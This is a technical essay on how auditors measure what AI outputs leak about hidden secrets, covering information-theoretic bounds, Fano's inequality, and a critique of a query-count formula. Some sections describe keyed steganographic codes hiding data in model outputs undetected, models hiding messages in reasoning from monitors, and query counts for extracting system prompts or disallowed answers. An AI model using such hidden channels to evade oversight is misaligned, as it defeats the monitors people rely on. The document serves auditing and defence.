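Suppose an agent writes the SHA-256 hash of a random 128-bit key to a log file. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a 256-bit string, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. Almost every key has a unique hash, so the log determines the key and the leakage is 128 bits. But no feasible decoder can do better than assign equal probability to all 2¹²⁸ keys, so the lower bound it gives on the leakage is zero.

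A critic that scores pairs could detect this leak in principle, since anyone with a candidate key can hash it and compare the result with the log. However, the critic would have to compute SHA-256 exactly, which a network has no realistic chance of learning from samples. The auditor would have to suspect a hash and program the check by hand. (Hashing protects only large secrets, because an observer can hash all 100 two-digit numbers in an instant and look for the match.)

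A code with a secret key defeats even that check. In the simplest case, the model and an accomplice share a random bit as the key, and the output is the hidden bit T, flipped if the key is 1. The output alone is a coin flip independent of T, so I(Z;T) is exactly zero, yet the accomplice can use the key to recover T. The lower bound of zero is therefore correct, but only for readers without the key. Measuring what the accomplice learns would require the key, which the auditor doesn't have.

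Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, tested a code of this kind on images. They used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates an image as a sequence of tokens, and a published method for choosing tokens with a secret key so that they encode a message. For each of 30 prompts, such as "a horse running through a meadow", they hid a made-up 20-digit card number in five images. A decoder with the key recovered the full number, about 66 bits, from all 150 images. With an ideal random key, these images have the same distribution as ordinary ones. With the pseudorandom keys used in practice, no efficient test should be able to tell the two apart, so a critic without the key would find nothing, even with more training.

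### Whether unreadable leakage matters

One reply is that information nobody can use does no harm, so an auditor should measure how much information a realistic reader could use. This argument is strong for the hash, because cryptographers have studied SHA-256 for more than two decades without finding a practical way to reverse it. Anyone who found one could also attack many systems besides the one that produced this log file.

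A reader's failure to decode the target gives much weaker grounds for confidence, because readers improve. In Holtzman and West's test, switching to another existing model nearly doubled the lower bound on leakage for the same stories. A claim about usable information should therefore include the date and a description of the reader, including its training data and any keys it has.

### Scoring outputs with the model's own probabilities

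An auditor who has access to the model's token probabilities doesn't need to train a decoder. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an output z with candidate secret t in the prompt is a product over its tokens:

$$p(z|t) = \prod_i p(z_i \mid z_1,\dots,z_{i-1},t).$$

If the auditor can list every possible secret, Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into the exact posterior:

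$$p(t|z) = \frac{p(t)\,p(z|t)}{\sum_{t'} p(t')\,p(z|t')}.$$

The method can handle a code that a model has learned, because the auditor runs the same weights that store the code. Even for the hash, the likelihood under the right key differs sharply from the likelihood under a wrong one, although nobody can recover the key from the log.

The earlier test of critics on an open model used the average log loss of this posterior. The auditor can average its entropy instead:

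$$I(Z;T) = H(T) - \mathbb{E}_z\big[H(T\mid Z=z)\big].$$

The two averages have the same expected value if the likelihoods are right, but the entropy is less noisy because it doesn't depend on which secret is the true one. In the one-bit example, the posterior is 80:20 for every output, so a single output gives the exact leakage of 0.278 bits. The log loss varies from output to output, and its average over 100 outputs has a standard deviation of 0.08 bits.

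Only sampling error remains, so the auditor can bound the leakage from above as well as below. For a two-digit secret, the posterior entropy lies between 0 and 6.64 bits, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of 0.26 bits for 1,000 outputs. If little leaks, nearly all the entropies are close to the maximum, and the empirical Bernstein inequality gives a smaller margin, about 0.06 bits when the standard deviation is 0.05 bits. An estimated average leakage of 0.02 bits would then support the claim that an output leaks at most 0.08 bits on average. The calculation requires 100,000 likelihoods, 100 for each output, but no training.

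### Posterior entropy in a private text generator

In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) use this identity to measure leakage from a system that protects its training data. They assigned 2,064 private records to 128 overlapping subsets, with each record in exactly 64, and adapted a copy of GPT-2-small to each subset. The hidden target is which subset the system really uses, so H(T) is 7 bits.

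For each token, all 128 models vote. The system adds noise to the real model's vote and releases the token with the highest noisy score. It sets the noise according to how much the models disagree, so that no token can leak more than a fixed budget, and adds no noise when they all agree. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each subset. The updated probabilities are the exact posterior, and their entropy gives the leakage.

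Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani ran 100 sessions of 4,096 tokens at each of three budgets. At the largest budget, 0.0625 nats, the posterior entropy was on average 0.0108 nats below its starting value. That is a leakage of 0.016 bits out of 7, or about 17% of the budget. The ratio was almost the same at the other two budgets.

A likely reason is that every token counts fully against the budget, although only tokens on which the models disagree can leak. In separate tests, the models disagreed on 16% to 17% of tokens. According to the paper, this explanation is consistent with the data but not demonstrated, because agreement wasn't recorded in the long sessions.

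At the smallest budget, the leakage was about 0.00004 nats, which is too small for an attack to have measured. The most probable subset was the real one in 1 of 100 sessions, compared with 1 in 128 for a random guess.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani point out that the identity is exact, but the average over sessions still has sampling error. The figure also covers the system's internal record, including noisy votes that users never see, so the released text can leak no more than this. But the result concerns only which subset is real, and low leakage about that doesn't keep private text out of the outputs. In another test, they forced half of the models to reproduce a planted phrase. At a budget where the outputs gave no detectable sign of whether the real model was in that half, the system still produced the phrase, at about the same rate whether or not it was.

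### Upper and lower bounds from a sample of secrets

Nobody can list every possible doctor's note. Poole and colleagues give a pair of bounds that need only a sample. The auditor draws K secrets, generates one output with each, and computes the likelihood of every output under every sampled secret. The lower bound is

$$L_K = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K \log\frac{p(z_i|t_i)}{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K p(z_i|t_j)}\right],$$

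which is InfoNCE with exact likelihoods in place of a critic, so it still can't exceed log K. The leave-one-out upper bound drops the true secret from the denominator:

$$U_K = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K \log\frac{p(z_i|t_i)}{\frac1{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i} p(z_i|t_j)}\right].$$

The upper bound rests on a fact about any distribution q over outputs that the auditor chooses without looking at the pair being scored:

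$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(z|t)}{q(z)}\right] = I(Z;T) + D\big(p(z)\,\|\,q(z)\big) \ge I(Z;T).$$

The average over the other K − 1 secrets serves as q. If it differs from the true distribution of outputs, the estimate rises.

Suppose there are four notes, and one letter's likelihoods under them are in the ratio 6:2:1:1, with its own note first. The average of all four is 2.5, so the letter contributes log₂(6/2.5) = 1.26 bits to the lower bound. The average of the other three is 1.33, so it contributes log₂(6/1.33) = 2.17 bits to the upper bound. The auditor averages the contributions to each bound over all the letters.

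The one-bit example shows how quickly the bounds close in on the true value of 0.278 bits.

| Sampled secrets K | Lower bound (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.139 | 0.600 |
| 8 | 0.245 | 0.318 |
| 32 | 0.270 | 0.287 |
| 128 | 0.276 | 0.280 |

The two bounds can be far apart when a lot leaks. A letter that quotes its own note may be 2³⁰⁰ times less likely under any other note. Such a letter adds 300 bits to the upper bound's sum but at most log₂ K bits to the lower bound's. The method is therefore most precise when leakage is low, which is when a developer wants to rely on it.

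The upper bound's main weakness is that it holds only for exact averages, and its terms have no obvious maximum, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply. Suppose the model quotes the note in 1 letter out of 1,000, and each quotation reveals 300 bits. The leakage is about 0.3 bits per letter, but 61% of samples of 500 letters would contain no quotation, and the estimate could then be close to zero. An exact posterior over a known list avoids this problem, because its entropy has known limits.

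Another choice of q is the same model with the secret removed from its prompt. This choice requires only two likelihoods for each output instead of K. The bound remains valid, but it will be loose if removing the secret also changes the text in other ways.

### When the likelihoods describe the real system

All of these calculations assume that p(z|t) describes the system whose outputs the observer sees, so the sampling settings, for example, have to match. Suppose the provider of the model in the one-bit example samples at a temperature of 0.5. Lowering the temperature makes likely tokens even more likely, so odds of 4 to 1 that the greeting matches the flag become 16 to 1, and the true leakage is 0.68 bits. An auditor who computes posterior entropies at the standard temperature of 1 would report 0.278 bits. Averaging the log loss instead would give 0.56 bits. A clear difference between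 the two averages is a warning that the likelihoods are wrong.

Software that runs after the model, such as a filter, can also add information about the secret if it compares the text with the secret, but not if it looks only at the text. Suppose a model writes a random digit, unrelated to a secret digit, and a filter blocks the answer if the two match. Every digit that gets through rules out one candidate. The answers leak 0.14 bits each on average, even though the model's own likelihoods show no leakage.

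The image code is a more extreme case. The card number never appeared in the model's prompt, because the code worked by changing how the system picked tokens. An auditor who scored the images with the network alone would find that the number made no difference, but scoring the whole system, including the keyed choice of tokens, would reveal the full leak.

When a model writes hidden reasoning before it answers, the probability of the answer is a sum over every reasoning text the model could have written, and there are far too many of these to add up. The auditor can instead count the reasoning as part of the output, which gives an upper limit on what the answer leaks. That limit may be very loose if the reasoning discusses the secret.

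An auditor also needs the model's weights, or an interface that returns the probability of any text under any prompt. A service that returns only text, or only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, isn't enough. Outside auditors of commercial models therefore usually need the developer's cooperation.

### Information between reasoning and answers

Anwar and colleagues use likelihoods to estimate how much a model's reasoning reveals about its final output. For each prompt x, they sample 16 pairs of reasoning z and output o, then compare the probability of each output after its own reasoning with its average probability after all 16:

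$$\hat I_i = \log \pi(o_i|z_i,x) - \log\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\pi(o_i|z_k,x),$$

where π is the model's own distribution. This is the lower bound above with K = 16, so it can't exceed 4 bits. The estimate serves as a training reward that encourages informative reasoning, for which a lower bound is suitable. To show that reasoning reveals little, an auditor would have to leave the output's own reasoning out of the average.

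Some reported estimates are negative. On difficult maths problems, the average was −0.116 nats for models trained on the task reward alone and −0.160 nats after the researchers added a reward for satisfying a monitor. The expected value of this formula can't be negative if the likelihoods are computed from the same distribution the text was sampled from. The researchers sampled text at a temperature of 1.2, so computing the likelihoods at 1 would break this condition and could explain the negative values. The training reward also divides each estimate by the output's length. If the reported averages include this step, short outputs count for more, which could also make the average negative.

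Anwar and colleagues also split the error of a reader that predicts some attribute Y of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, from the reasoning. They treat the reader as working in two steps. It first predicts the output from the reasoning with a distribution q, then judges the attribute of that output with a function v. If g is the correct judgement, the reader's total error is at most

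$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\pi(O|X,Z)\,\|\,q(O|X,Z))\big]}_{\text{information gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(g(Y|X,O)\,\|\,v(Y|X,O))\big]}_{\text{elicitation error}}.$$

The information gap is large when the reader can't predict the model's output from its reasoning, as would happen if the reasoning used a private code. The elicitation error is large when the reader would misjudge the attribute even if it were given the output. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate in current models, because these models have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning.

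The information gap and the elicitation error add up to the approximation gap of the decoder bound. An auditor who has upper bounds on both can add them to the decoder's lower bound to get an upper bound on what the reasoning reveals about the attribute. For example, if the lower bound is 0.05 bits, the information gap is zero, and the elicitation error is at most 0.02 bits, then the reasoning reveals at most 0.07 bits.

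Using the model itself to predict its outputs makes the information gap zero, and a program that checks the attribute without error removes the elicitation error. For example, the auditor could have the model finish the same reasoning 100 times and count how many of the resulting programs cheat. The fraction that cheat directly estimates the ideal reader's probability. With 100 samples, this method underestimates the remaining uncertainty by up to about 0.007 bits and so slightly overestimates the leakage, which is harmless for a claim that little leaks.

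### Upper bounds that rely on a learned model

Without access to likelihoods, an auditor can train a network q(z|t) to predict the output from the secret. CLUB, short for contrastive log-ratio upper bound, is the best-known estimator of this kind. It compares the network's log probabilities on true pairs and on shuffled pairs:

$$I_{CLUB} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[\log q(z|t)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuf}}[\log q(z|t)].$$

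CLUB never falls below the leakage if q is the exact conditional distribution. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so the shuffled term is at most the average of log p(z), and subtracting it from the term for matched pairs gives at least I(Z;T). In the one-bit example, CLUB gives 0.600 bits, the same as the leave-one-out bound with two secrets.

But the guarantee disappears when the auditor has to learn q. A network that ignores the secret gives the same probability to true and shuffled pairs, so CLUB is zero however much leaks. More generally, its difference from the true value is

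$$I_{CLUB} - I(Z;T) = D\big(p(z)p(t)\,\|\,q(z|t)p(t)\big) - D\big(p(z,t)\,\|\,q(z|t)p(t)\big).$$

CLUB is an upper bound on the leakage only if the learned distribution is at least as close to the distribution of true pairs as to that of shuffled pairs. The bound is most fragile when little leaks, which is when a developer would want to use it, because the two distributions are then almost the same and a small error in the network can bring the learned distribution closer to the shuffled pairs.

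Engineers who test chips for leaks have a related problem. They measure a chip's power consumption while it uses a secret key, fit a statistical model of the measurements for each key value, and calculate two figures from the model. Perceived information is the entropy of the key minus the model's log loss on real measurements, so it is a decoder bound. Hypothetical information is what the chip would leak if the fitted model were exactly right. If the two figures are far apart, the model is wrong.

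The table applies these measures to the one-bit example. Each row is a model that always assigns the same probability, its stated confidence, to the feature matching the flag. The true leakage is 0.278 bits in every row.

| Stated confidence | Perceived information | Hypothetical information | CLUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.200 | 0.066 | 0.268 |
| 0.80 | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.600 |
| 0.99 | −0.340 | 0.919 | 1.989 |

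When the model's confidence is 0.65, all three figures are below the true leakage. An underconfident model can therefore make a system look safer than it is on every measure, including the nominal upper bound.

Hypothetical information is guaranteed to be at least as large as the true leakage on average in one case, when the fitted model is a plain tally and the engineer knows how the keys are distributed. Chip measurements can be simple enough to tally, but free text is too complex.

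A tally can still work for a language model if the observer sees only a simple feature of the text. For example, someone who intercepts encrypted replies may learn only their length. If the secret is a yes/no value and the auditor sorts 10,000 replies into 20 groups by length, the tally overestimates the leak by only about 0.0014 bits on average. After adding a margin for sampling error, the auditor could make a meaningful claim that little leaks to this observer.

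### Limits fixed by design

Some systems can't leak more than a known amount, whatever the model does. A reply chosen from 16 fixed options carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and a yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit. These limits hold against every reader, with any key and any amount of computing power. But they cover only what the auditor counted as output, so a variable delay before the reply could leak more.

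The private text generator's budget is also a limit of this kind. It allowed more leakage than was measured, but it held before anyone took a measurement.

Kalai and colleagues obtain a limit for free-form outputs by combining several models, s of which are safe. The method, consensus sampling, works without identifying the safe ones. In each round, it picks a model at random, samples an output from it and looks up the probability that each model gives to that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it returns no answer.

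An output will almost never be accepted if only one model gives it a high probability. Suppose two of three models are safe. If one model gives its own coded image a probability of 1 and the other two give it almost zero, the average of the two lowest probabilities is almost zero, and so is the chance of acceptance.

This rule ensures that no output is more than R times as likely as it would be under the safe models. Suppose the unsafe models want to pass on a secret message that the safe models don't know. With the safe models' distribution, plus a share for returning no answer, as the reference q in the earlier upper bound, the ratio p(z|t)/q(z) never exceeds R + 1. Hence

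$$I(Z;T) \le \log_2(R+1) \text{ bits}.$$

Kalai and colleagues also give a more intuitive argument. The procedure is equivalent to drawing R outputs from the safe models and letting the unsafe models influence only which one, if any, is returned. That choice has R + 1 options, so it can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits.

In the image experiment, one of three sources hid the card number and the other two produced ordinary images. With R = 4, the limit is 2.3 bits per image, while the card number is 66 bits. Consensus sampling returned no coded images for the 30 prompts, though 30 trials can't rule out a true rate of up to 12%. It returned no answer for 37% of prompts when R was 1 and always returned an answer when R was 4. These conditions were favourable because both ordinary sources were the same model and gave every image the same probability.

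The limit applies to each response separately, so at 2.3 bits each, 29 responses could in principle carry the whole card number. The mutual-information result also assumes a fixed prompt. If the prompt depends on the message, the safe models' answers may reveal something about the message too, and Kalai and colleagues use a different measure of leakage for that case.

The larger obstacle is that the safe models must give similar probabilities to the same outputs. Independently trained language models rarely do this for long texts, because small differences in the probabilities they give to wording and punctuation multiply with every token. The method would then almost never return an answer. It is better suited to short or tightly specified answers, such as a yes/no decision or a chemical formula.

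## From bits to guessing odds and query counts

Readers of a leakage figure often want to know how likely an observer is to guess the secret, or how many answers the observer would need to see. The number of bits limits both, but the same number is compatible with many different guessing odds and query counts.

### Fano's inequality in both directions

Suppose an observer sees the output Z, makes one guess at a target T with M possible values, and is wrong with probability P. The remaining uncertainty about T has two parts. One is whether the guess is right, which is at most h(P) bits. The other applies only when the guess is wrong, and is the question of which of the other M − 1 values is correct. Fano's inequality adds them up:

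$$H(T\mid Z) \le h(P) + P\log_2(M-1).$$

For a fair bit, the second term is zero. In the one-bit example, where a feature of the output matches a hidden flag 80% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is 0.722 bits. So h(P) is at least 0.722 and P is at least 20%, which means no reader of that feature can be right more than 80% of the time. Conversely, if a reader is wrong 20% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.722 bits, so the output leaks at least 0.278 bits.

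Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give a simpler form for M equally likely values:

$$P \ge 1 - \frac{I(Z;T)+1}{\log_2 M}.$$

They explain it by comparing the information revealed with the initial uncertainty. The two must be close for errors to be rare. The simpler form is looser, and for a fair bit it gives a negative number, so it sets no limit.

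An auditor can turn any reader's held-out error rate into a lower bound on leakage. Turning bits into a minimum error rate requires an upper bound on leakage, so a decoder's score, which is a lower bound, can't be used. For example, Fairoze and colleagues' best lower bound for Claude Opus 4.6 was 4.58 bits of a two-digit secret. If that were the true leakage, Fano's inequality would imply that every reader gets at least 20% of secrets wrong, but one decoder made no mistakes on the test secrets.

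### Equal bits, unequal odds

Even when the leakage is known exactly, Fano's inequality gives only an upper limit on an observer's odds of guessing correctly. Suppose the flag appears openly in 27.8% of answers and the rest are unrelated to it. This also leaks 0.278 bits, but the best reader is right only 63.9% of the time, compared with 80% for the feature in the one-bit example. For a fair bit and this much leakage, the best reader's accuracy always lies between these two values.

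More bits don't always improve the odds either. A second independent feature that also matches the flag 80% of the time raises the leakage from 0.278 to 0.461 bits. When the two features agree, the observer guesses the value they indicate, and when they disagree, the observer has to guess at random. The guess is still right 80% of the time overall, but the observer now knows which guesses are more reliable.

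The differences become enormous when secrets are long. Aarhus University's lecture slides *Quantitative security* (2025) reproduce two short programs that the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith compared in 2009. For a random 128-bit key, the programs work as follows.

- Program A prints the whole key if its last three bits are all 0, and otherwise prints the number 1.
- Program B always prints the last 17 bits of the key.

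Program A leaks 16.17 bits and program B leaks 17 bits, so by mutual information B is slightly worse. But an observer of program A learns the whole key one time in eight, while an observer of program B has to guess the other 111 bits and has a 1 in 2¹¹¹ chance of being right.

Fano's inequality barely distinguishes programs A and B. It gives a minimum error rate of 86.6% for program A, where the true rate is 87.5%, and 85.9% for program B, where the true rate is practically 100%. Because program A's true rate is so close to its minimum, no general lower bound based on mutual information could be much higher. According to *Source-level reasoning* (2024), Smith's point is that Shannon's measures fail to show whether a leak does damage.

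A language model that quotes a key in one answer out of eight resembles program A, and one that always reveals a few characters resembles program B.

### Min-entropy leakage

Smith's alternative measures the chance of a correct guess directly. The vulnerability of a target is the probability that the best single guess is right, before or after seeing the output:

$$V(T) = \max_t p(t), \qquad V(T\mid Z) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\max_t p(t\mid z)\big].$$

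Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the ratio between them:

$$L_\infty = \log_2\frac{V(T\mid Z)}{V(T)}.$$

Each bit of min-entropy leakage doubles the chance of a correct guess. In the one-bit example, the chance rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so the min-entropy leakage is log₂ 1.6, or 0.678 bits. The output that states the flag in 27.8% of answers has the same mutual information as that example, but its min-entropy leakage is only 0.354 bits.

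The table adds a program C, also from Smith, which prints everything except the last three bits of the key.

| Program | Mutual information (bits) | Chance of a correct guess | Min-entropy leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: whole key, one time in eight | 16.17 | 1 in 8 | 125 |
| B: last 17 bits | 17 | 1 in 2¹¹¹ | 17 |
| C: all but the last three bits | 125 | 1 in 8 | 125 |

Min-entropy leakage distinguishes A from B but not A from C. An observer who can try eight keys always succeeds against C, but only about one time in eight against A. Smith's general rule is that m guesses succeed with probability at most m times the vulnerability. An auditor who expects an observer to get several attempts, as on a login page that locks after five, should measure the probability of success within that many attempts.

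Vulnerability is one minus the smallest achievable error rate (Smith, 2011), and the F-BLEAU estimator estimates that error rate. Min-entropy leakage is easy to bound from below because any decoder's accuracy is a lower bound on V(T|Z), even if the decoder is poorly calibrated. If a decoder fixed in advance gets 100 out of 100 two-digit secrets right, its true accuracy is at least 97.05% at 95% confidence, so the min-entropy leakage is at least log₂(100 × 0.9705), or 6.60 bits.

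### A formula for the number of queries

Kaneko and Baldwin try to convert bits into a number of queries. Their main theorem states that an observer who wants an error rate of at most ε needs at least

$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}$$

queries, where I(Z;T) is the leakage per query. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, recommends using the formula to decide how much a service may reveal and how many queries it may allow. *Spore* (2026) has already reused it as a theoretical minimum for a new set of measurements.

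Kaneko and Baldwin tested the formula on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three versions of OLMo 2 and two of Llama 4. The tasks were recovering a system prompt, obtaining a disallowed answer, and recovering text that a model had been trained to forget. For each task, they counted the queries until the first success, up to a limit of 2,000, and varied whether the observer could see reasoning text and token probabilities along with the answer.

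They estimated the leakage with a critic built on RoBERTa, a text encoder from 2019. They froze the encoder and trained two added layers and a small output network for 20,000 steps with a batch size of 32. For each data point, they computed the Donsker–Varadhan, NWJ and InfoNCE bounds and reported the largest. Choosing the largest tends to favour estimates that are too high by chance.

If the number of queries N is inversely proportional to the leakage I, a plot of log N against log I has a slope of −1. With adaptive querying, where each query depends on earlier answers, the seven models had average slopes between −0.97 and −1.03. With fixed sets of paraphrased queries, the average slopes were between −0.32 and 0.26. The paper states that none of the adaptive slopes differs significantly from −1. Its table lists a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1, but one value that low is not surprising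 among so many regressions.

Both the formula and the interpretation of the slope fail the checks below, even though the agreement looks impressive. These checks are new calculations, not published findings, and a reader can repeat them by hand.

### The direction of the estimate

Suppose first that the formula is correct. It divides by the leakage, so underestimating the leakage makes the number of queries too high. With ε = 0.01 and a true leakage of 0.5 bits, the formula gives about 13 queries. If a weak critic finds only 0.1 bits, the formula gives about 66. A developer who relied on that figure might allow 50 queries per user and believe that nobody could succeed.

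Kaneko and Baldwin call their estimate conservative because it is a lower bound. MBZUAI also calls the estimates conservative, though "still approximations", and concludes that N × I limits an observer's progress. But a minimum number of queries is a safety claim, so it needs an upper bound on I.

### The minimum for a yes/no target

The formula also fails when the output reveals the target exactly. If a model outputs a fair hidden bit directly, the leakage is 1 bit and one query is enough, but the formula gives a minimum of 6.6 queries for an error rate of 1%.

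The one-bit example, where the leak is partial, shows the same problem. At 0.278 bits per answer, the formula gives 24 queries, but an observer who takes the majority of 13 independent answers is wrong only 0.7% of the time.

The error is in the last step of the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin start from Fano's inequality, which for a fair bit gives

$$N\cdot I \ge 1 - h(\varepsilon).$$

They then note that the entropy term h(ε) is smaller than log₂(1/ε), and conclude that N × I is at least log₂(1/ε). But the inequality subtracts h(ε) from 1, so replacing h(ε) with the larger log₂(1/ε) gives only N × I ≥ 1 − log₂(1/ε). At an error rate of 1%, the right side is −5.6 bits, which sets no limit. The claimed bound would require an observer to collect 6.6 bits at that error rate, but no argument of this kind can require more than the 1 bit that a fair bit contains.

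Under the correct inequality, an error rate of 1% requires at least 0.919 bits. At 0.278 bits per answer, that means at least 4 answers, which is a valid minimum but well below the 13 that the observer needs. Accounting for repetition between answers raises the minimum above five, because five answers leak only 0.764 bits in total.

Another step fails when the queries are adaptive, because the proof assumes that no query can reveal more than the most informative first query. Suppose the secret is one of four names, arranged in two pairs. Question A has a 50% chance of revealing the pair and otherwise returns a blank. Question B separates the names in the first pair but returns a random answer if the secret is in the second, and question C does the reverse. Each question leaks 0.5 bits if asked first. But an observer who asks A, then B or C depending on the answer, learns 1.25 bits on average,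 more than the 1 bit the proof allows for two queries. The proof would need to use the maximum leakage over everything the observer might already know.

### Longer and continuous targets

For a target with K equally likely values, Kaneko and Baldwin derive a sound minimum for answers that are independent given the target:

$$N \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I(Z;T)}.$$

They then replace the numerator with log₂(1/ε) whenever that is smaller. This is valid but makes the bound much weaker. For a 128-bit key and an error rate of 1%, the numerator drops from 125.7 bits to 6.6, so at 0.5 bits per answer, the minimum number of answers falls from 252 to 14. The number of answers needed to recover a long secret depends mainly on the secret's length and very little on the permitted error rate.

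For a continuous target, such as a salary, they require an estimate within a distance δ of the true value. Their inequality contains the logarithm of the target's range divided by δ, and they say that log₂(1/ε) becomes the largest term as ε shrinks. But they assume that the range and δ are fixed, and in that case the inequality has no such term. The term appears only if the observer also demands more precision as ε shrinks, as they assume in an appendix. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) gives a version of Fano's inequality for continuous targets that is based on volumes. For a salary, it compares the range of possible salaries with the range of acceptable answers.

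### The sequential test

Kaneko and Baldwin also argue that an observer can nearly reach their minimum number of queries with a sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed for quality control. The observer starts with even odds, updates them after each answer and stops when they favor one hypothesis strongly enough.

In the one-bit example, every answer multiplies the odds by 4 in favour of one value of the flag, which is 2 bits of evidence. For an error rate of 1%, the observer stops at odds of 99 to 1 or better, which takes a lead of four answers. Four out of five answers point the right way, so the average progress per answer is

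$$0.8\times 2 - 0.2\times 2 = 1.2 \text{ bits}.$$

This is the KL divergence between the output distributions for the two values of the flag. The test takes 6.6 answers on average and is wrong 0.4% of the time.

The paper equates mutual information with the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. In this example that average is 1.2 bits, but the mutual information is 0.278 bits, because it compares each output distribution with the mixture of the two, which is much closer to each of them than they are to each other. The paper also says that the KL divergence and the mutual information differ by a factor of at most 2, but here the factor is 4.3.

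The table repeats the calculation for features of different strengths, with an error rate of at most 1%.

| Feature matches flag | Mutual information (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Formula's minimum | Average answers in sequential test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.029 | 0.117 | 228.7 | 59.1 |
| 80% | 0.278 | 1.200 | 23.9 | 6.6 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 2.536 | 12.5 | 3.7 |
| 99% | 0.919 | 6.497 | 7.2 | 1.0 |

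The test needs about 14% to 30% of the supposed minimum. *Spore* treats the slope of log error against queries as the number of bits extracted per query, which has the same problem. If one answer reveals a uniformly random bit with 99.9% reliability, the error falls to 0.1% after a single query. The slope is then about 10 bits per query, even though the target contains only 1 bit.

For a yes/no target, the formula does scale correctly with the permitted error ε. As ε approaches zero, the number of answers an observer must collect in one batch grows in proportion to log(1/ε). The exact rate depends on the Chernoff information, which is 0.322 bits in the one-bit example and very close to the mutual information when the leak is weak. For weak leaks, log(1/ε)/I is therefore a reasonable approximation at very small error rates, but not a guaranteed minimum.

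### What the measured slope reflects

If the theorem is wrong, one possible explanation for the slopes near −1 is how the experiment defines its target. T is a flag for whether the reply counts as a success, and the critic takes that same reply as input. For disallowed answers, the flag depends on the reply alone, so the "leakage" is just the flag's entropy, h(p), where p is the success rate.

If each query succeeds independently with probability p, the first success takes 1/p queries on average.

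| Success rate p | Average queries 1/p | Flag's entropy h(p) (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.469 |

Plotting the logarithms of the last two columns against each other gives a slope of about −1.2, even though nobody has learned anything about a hidden target. The table also nearly reproduces the paper's main result, that revealing reasoning or token probabilities adds about 0.5 bits per query and cuts the typical number of queries needed to get disallowed answers from thousands to tens. In the table, raising the success rate from 0.1% to 10% adds 0.46 bits and cuts the average from 1,000 queries to 10.

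The measured slopes are closer to −1.0 than to −1.2, so base rates alone don't reproduce them exactly. An imperfect critic could explain the difference. If the critic recovered all of the flag's entropy at a success rate of 10% but only 41% of it at 0.1%, where it has few successes to learn from, the slope would be −1.0. The paper doesn't give the success rates in the critic's data, so we can't tell whether this happened.

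MBZUAI cites the contrast with fixed queries as evidence that observers get closer to the minimum by using the leaked bits. Base rates could also produce that contrast. Adaptive methods can use the extra outputs to succeed more often, which changes the number of queries and the flag's entropy. A fixed list of queries succeeds equally often whatever the observer can see, so much of the variation in estimated leakage would be noise, and the slope could be close to zero.

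The theorem and the experiment also define T differently. The theorem treats T as a fixed secret about which every answer adds evidence, while in the experiment T is a success flag computed separately for each reply. In an October 2025 version, Kaneko and Baldwin assumed that the output-target pairs are independent across queries, which would mean that earlier answers give no information about later flags. The later version drops this assumption but still computes T from the reply.

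A better test would be to plant a fixed secret, measure the leakage per answer, and count how many answers a reader needs to identify the secret. In the original experiment, plotting h(p) beside each leakage estimate could rule out base rates as an explanation.

### What survives

The query counts don't depend on the critic or the theorem. When only the answer was visible, adaptive methods needed about a thousand queries. Adding token probabilities reduced this to about a hundred, and showing the reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. A developer can use these counts directly as evidence that the extra outputs helped these methods on these models and tasks.

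The advice on sampling settings is less general, because lowering the temperature can increase leakage about a hidden target. Kaneko and Baldwin found that lower temperatures were associated with less measured leakage and more queries, and MBZUAI suggests lower-entropy sampling to compensate for revealing more. In the one-bit example, however, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the greeting follow the flag more reliably and raises the leakage from 0.278 to 0.68 bits.

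Fano's inequality can still give a valid minimum number of answers if the auditor has an upper bound on leakage. Suppose exact token probabilities support an upper bound of 0.08 bits per answer on leakage about a two-digit secret. An observer who is wrong at most 1% of the time has at most 0.15 bits of uncertainty left, so the answers must supply at least 6.50 of the secret's 6.64 bits. If the prompts are fixed in advance and the answers are independent given the secret, the observer needs at least 82 answers.

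When queries are not independent, an observer may learn more or less from them than independence would predict. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) studied firms that disguise their prices and costs before asking a language model about them. Each of 60 firms asked 16 questions about the same product. When every question used a new random disguise, an observer of the linked questions recovered more of the original numbers as the questions accumulated. When all 16 questions used the same disguise, recovery stayed close to the level for a single question, so multiplying the leakage from one question by 16 would greatly overstate what the observer learns in that case.

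### What a leakage report should state

Readers can check or compare a figure in bits only if the report also gives the details in the table. The right-hand column describes a hypothetical audit.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | A two-digit number in the system prompt, drawn again for each sample |
| Prior | Uniform over 100 values, so H(T) = 6.64 bits |
| Outputs | One answer per secret, text only, at temperature 1, to prompts chosen independently of the secret |
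| Reader | A fine-tuned language model with 1.5 billion parameters that sees the prompt and the full answer, trained on 8,000 secrets |
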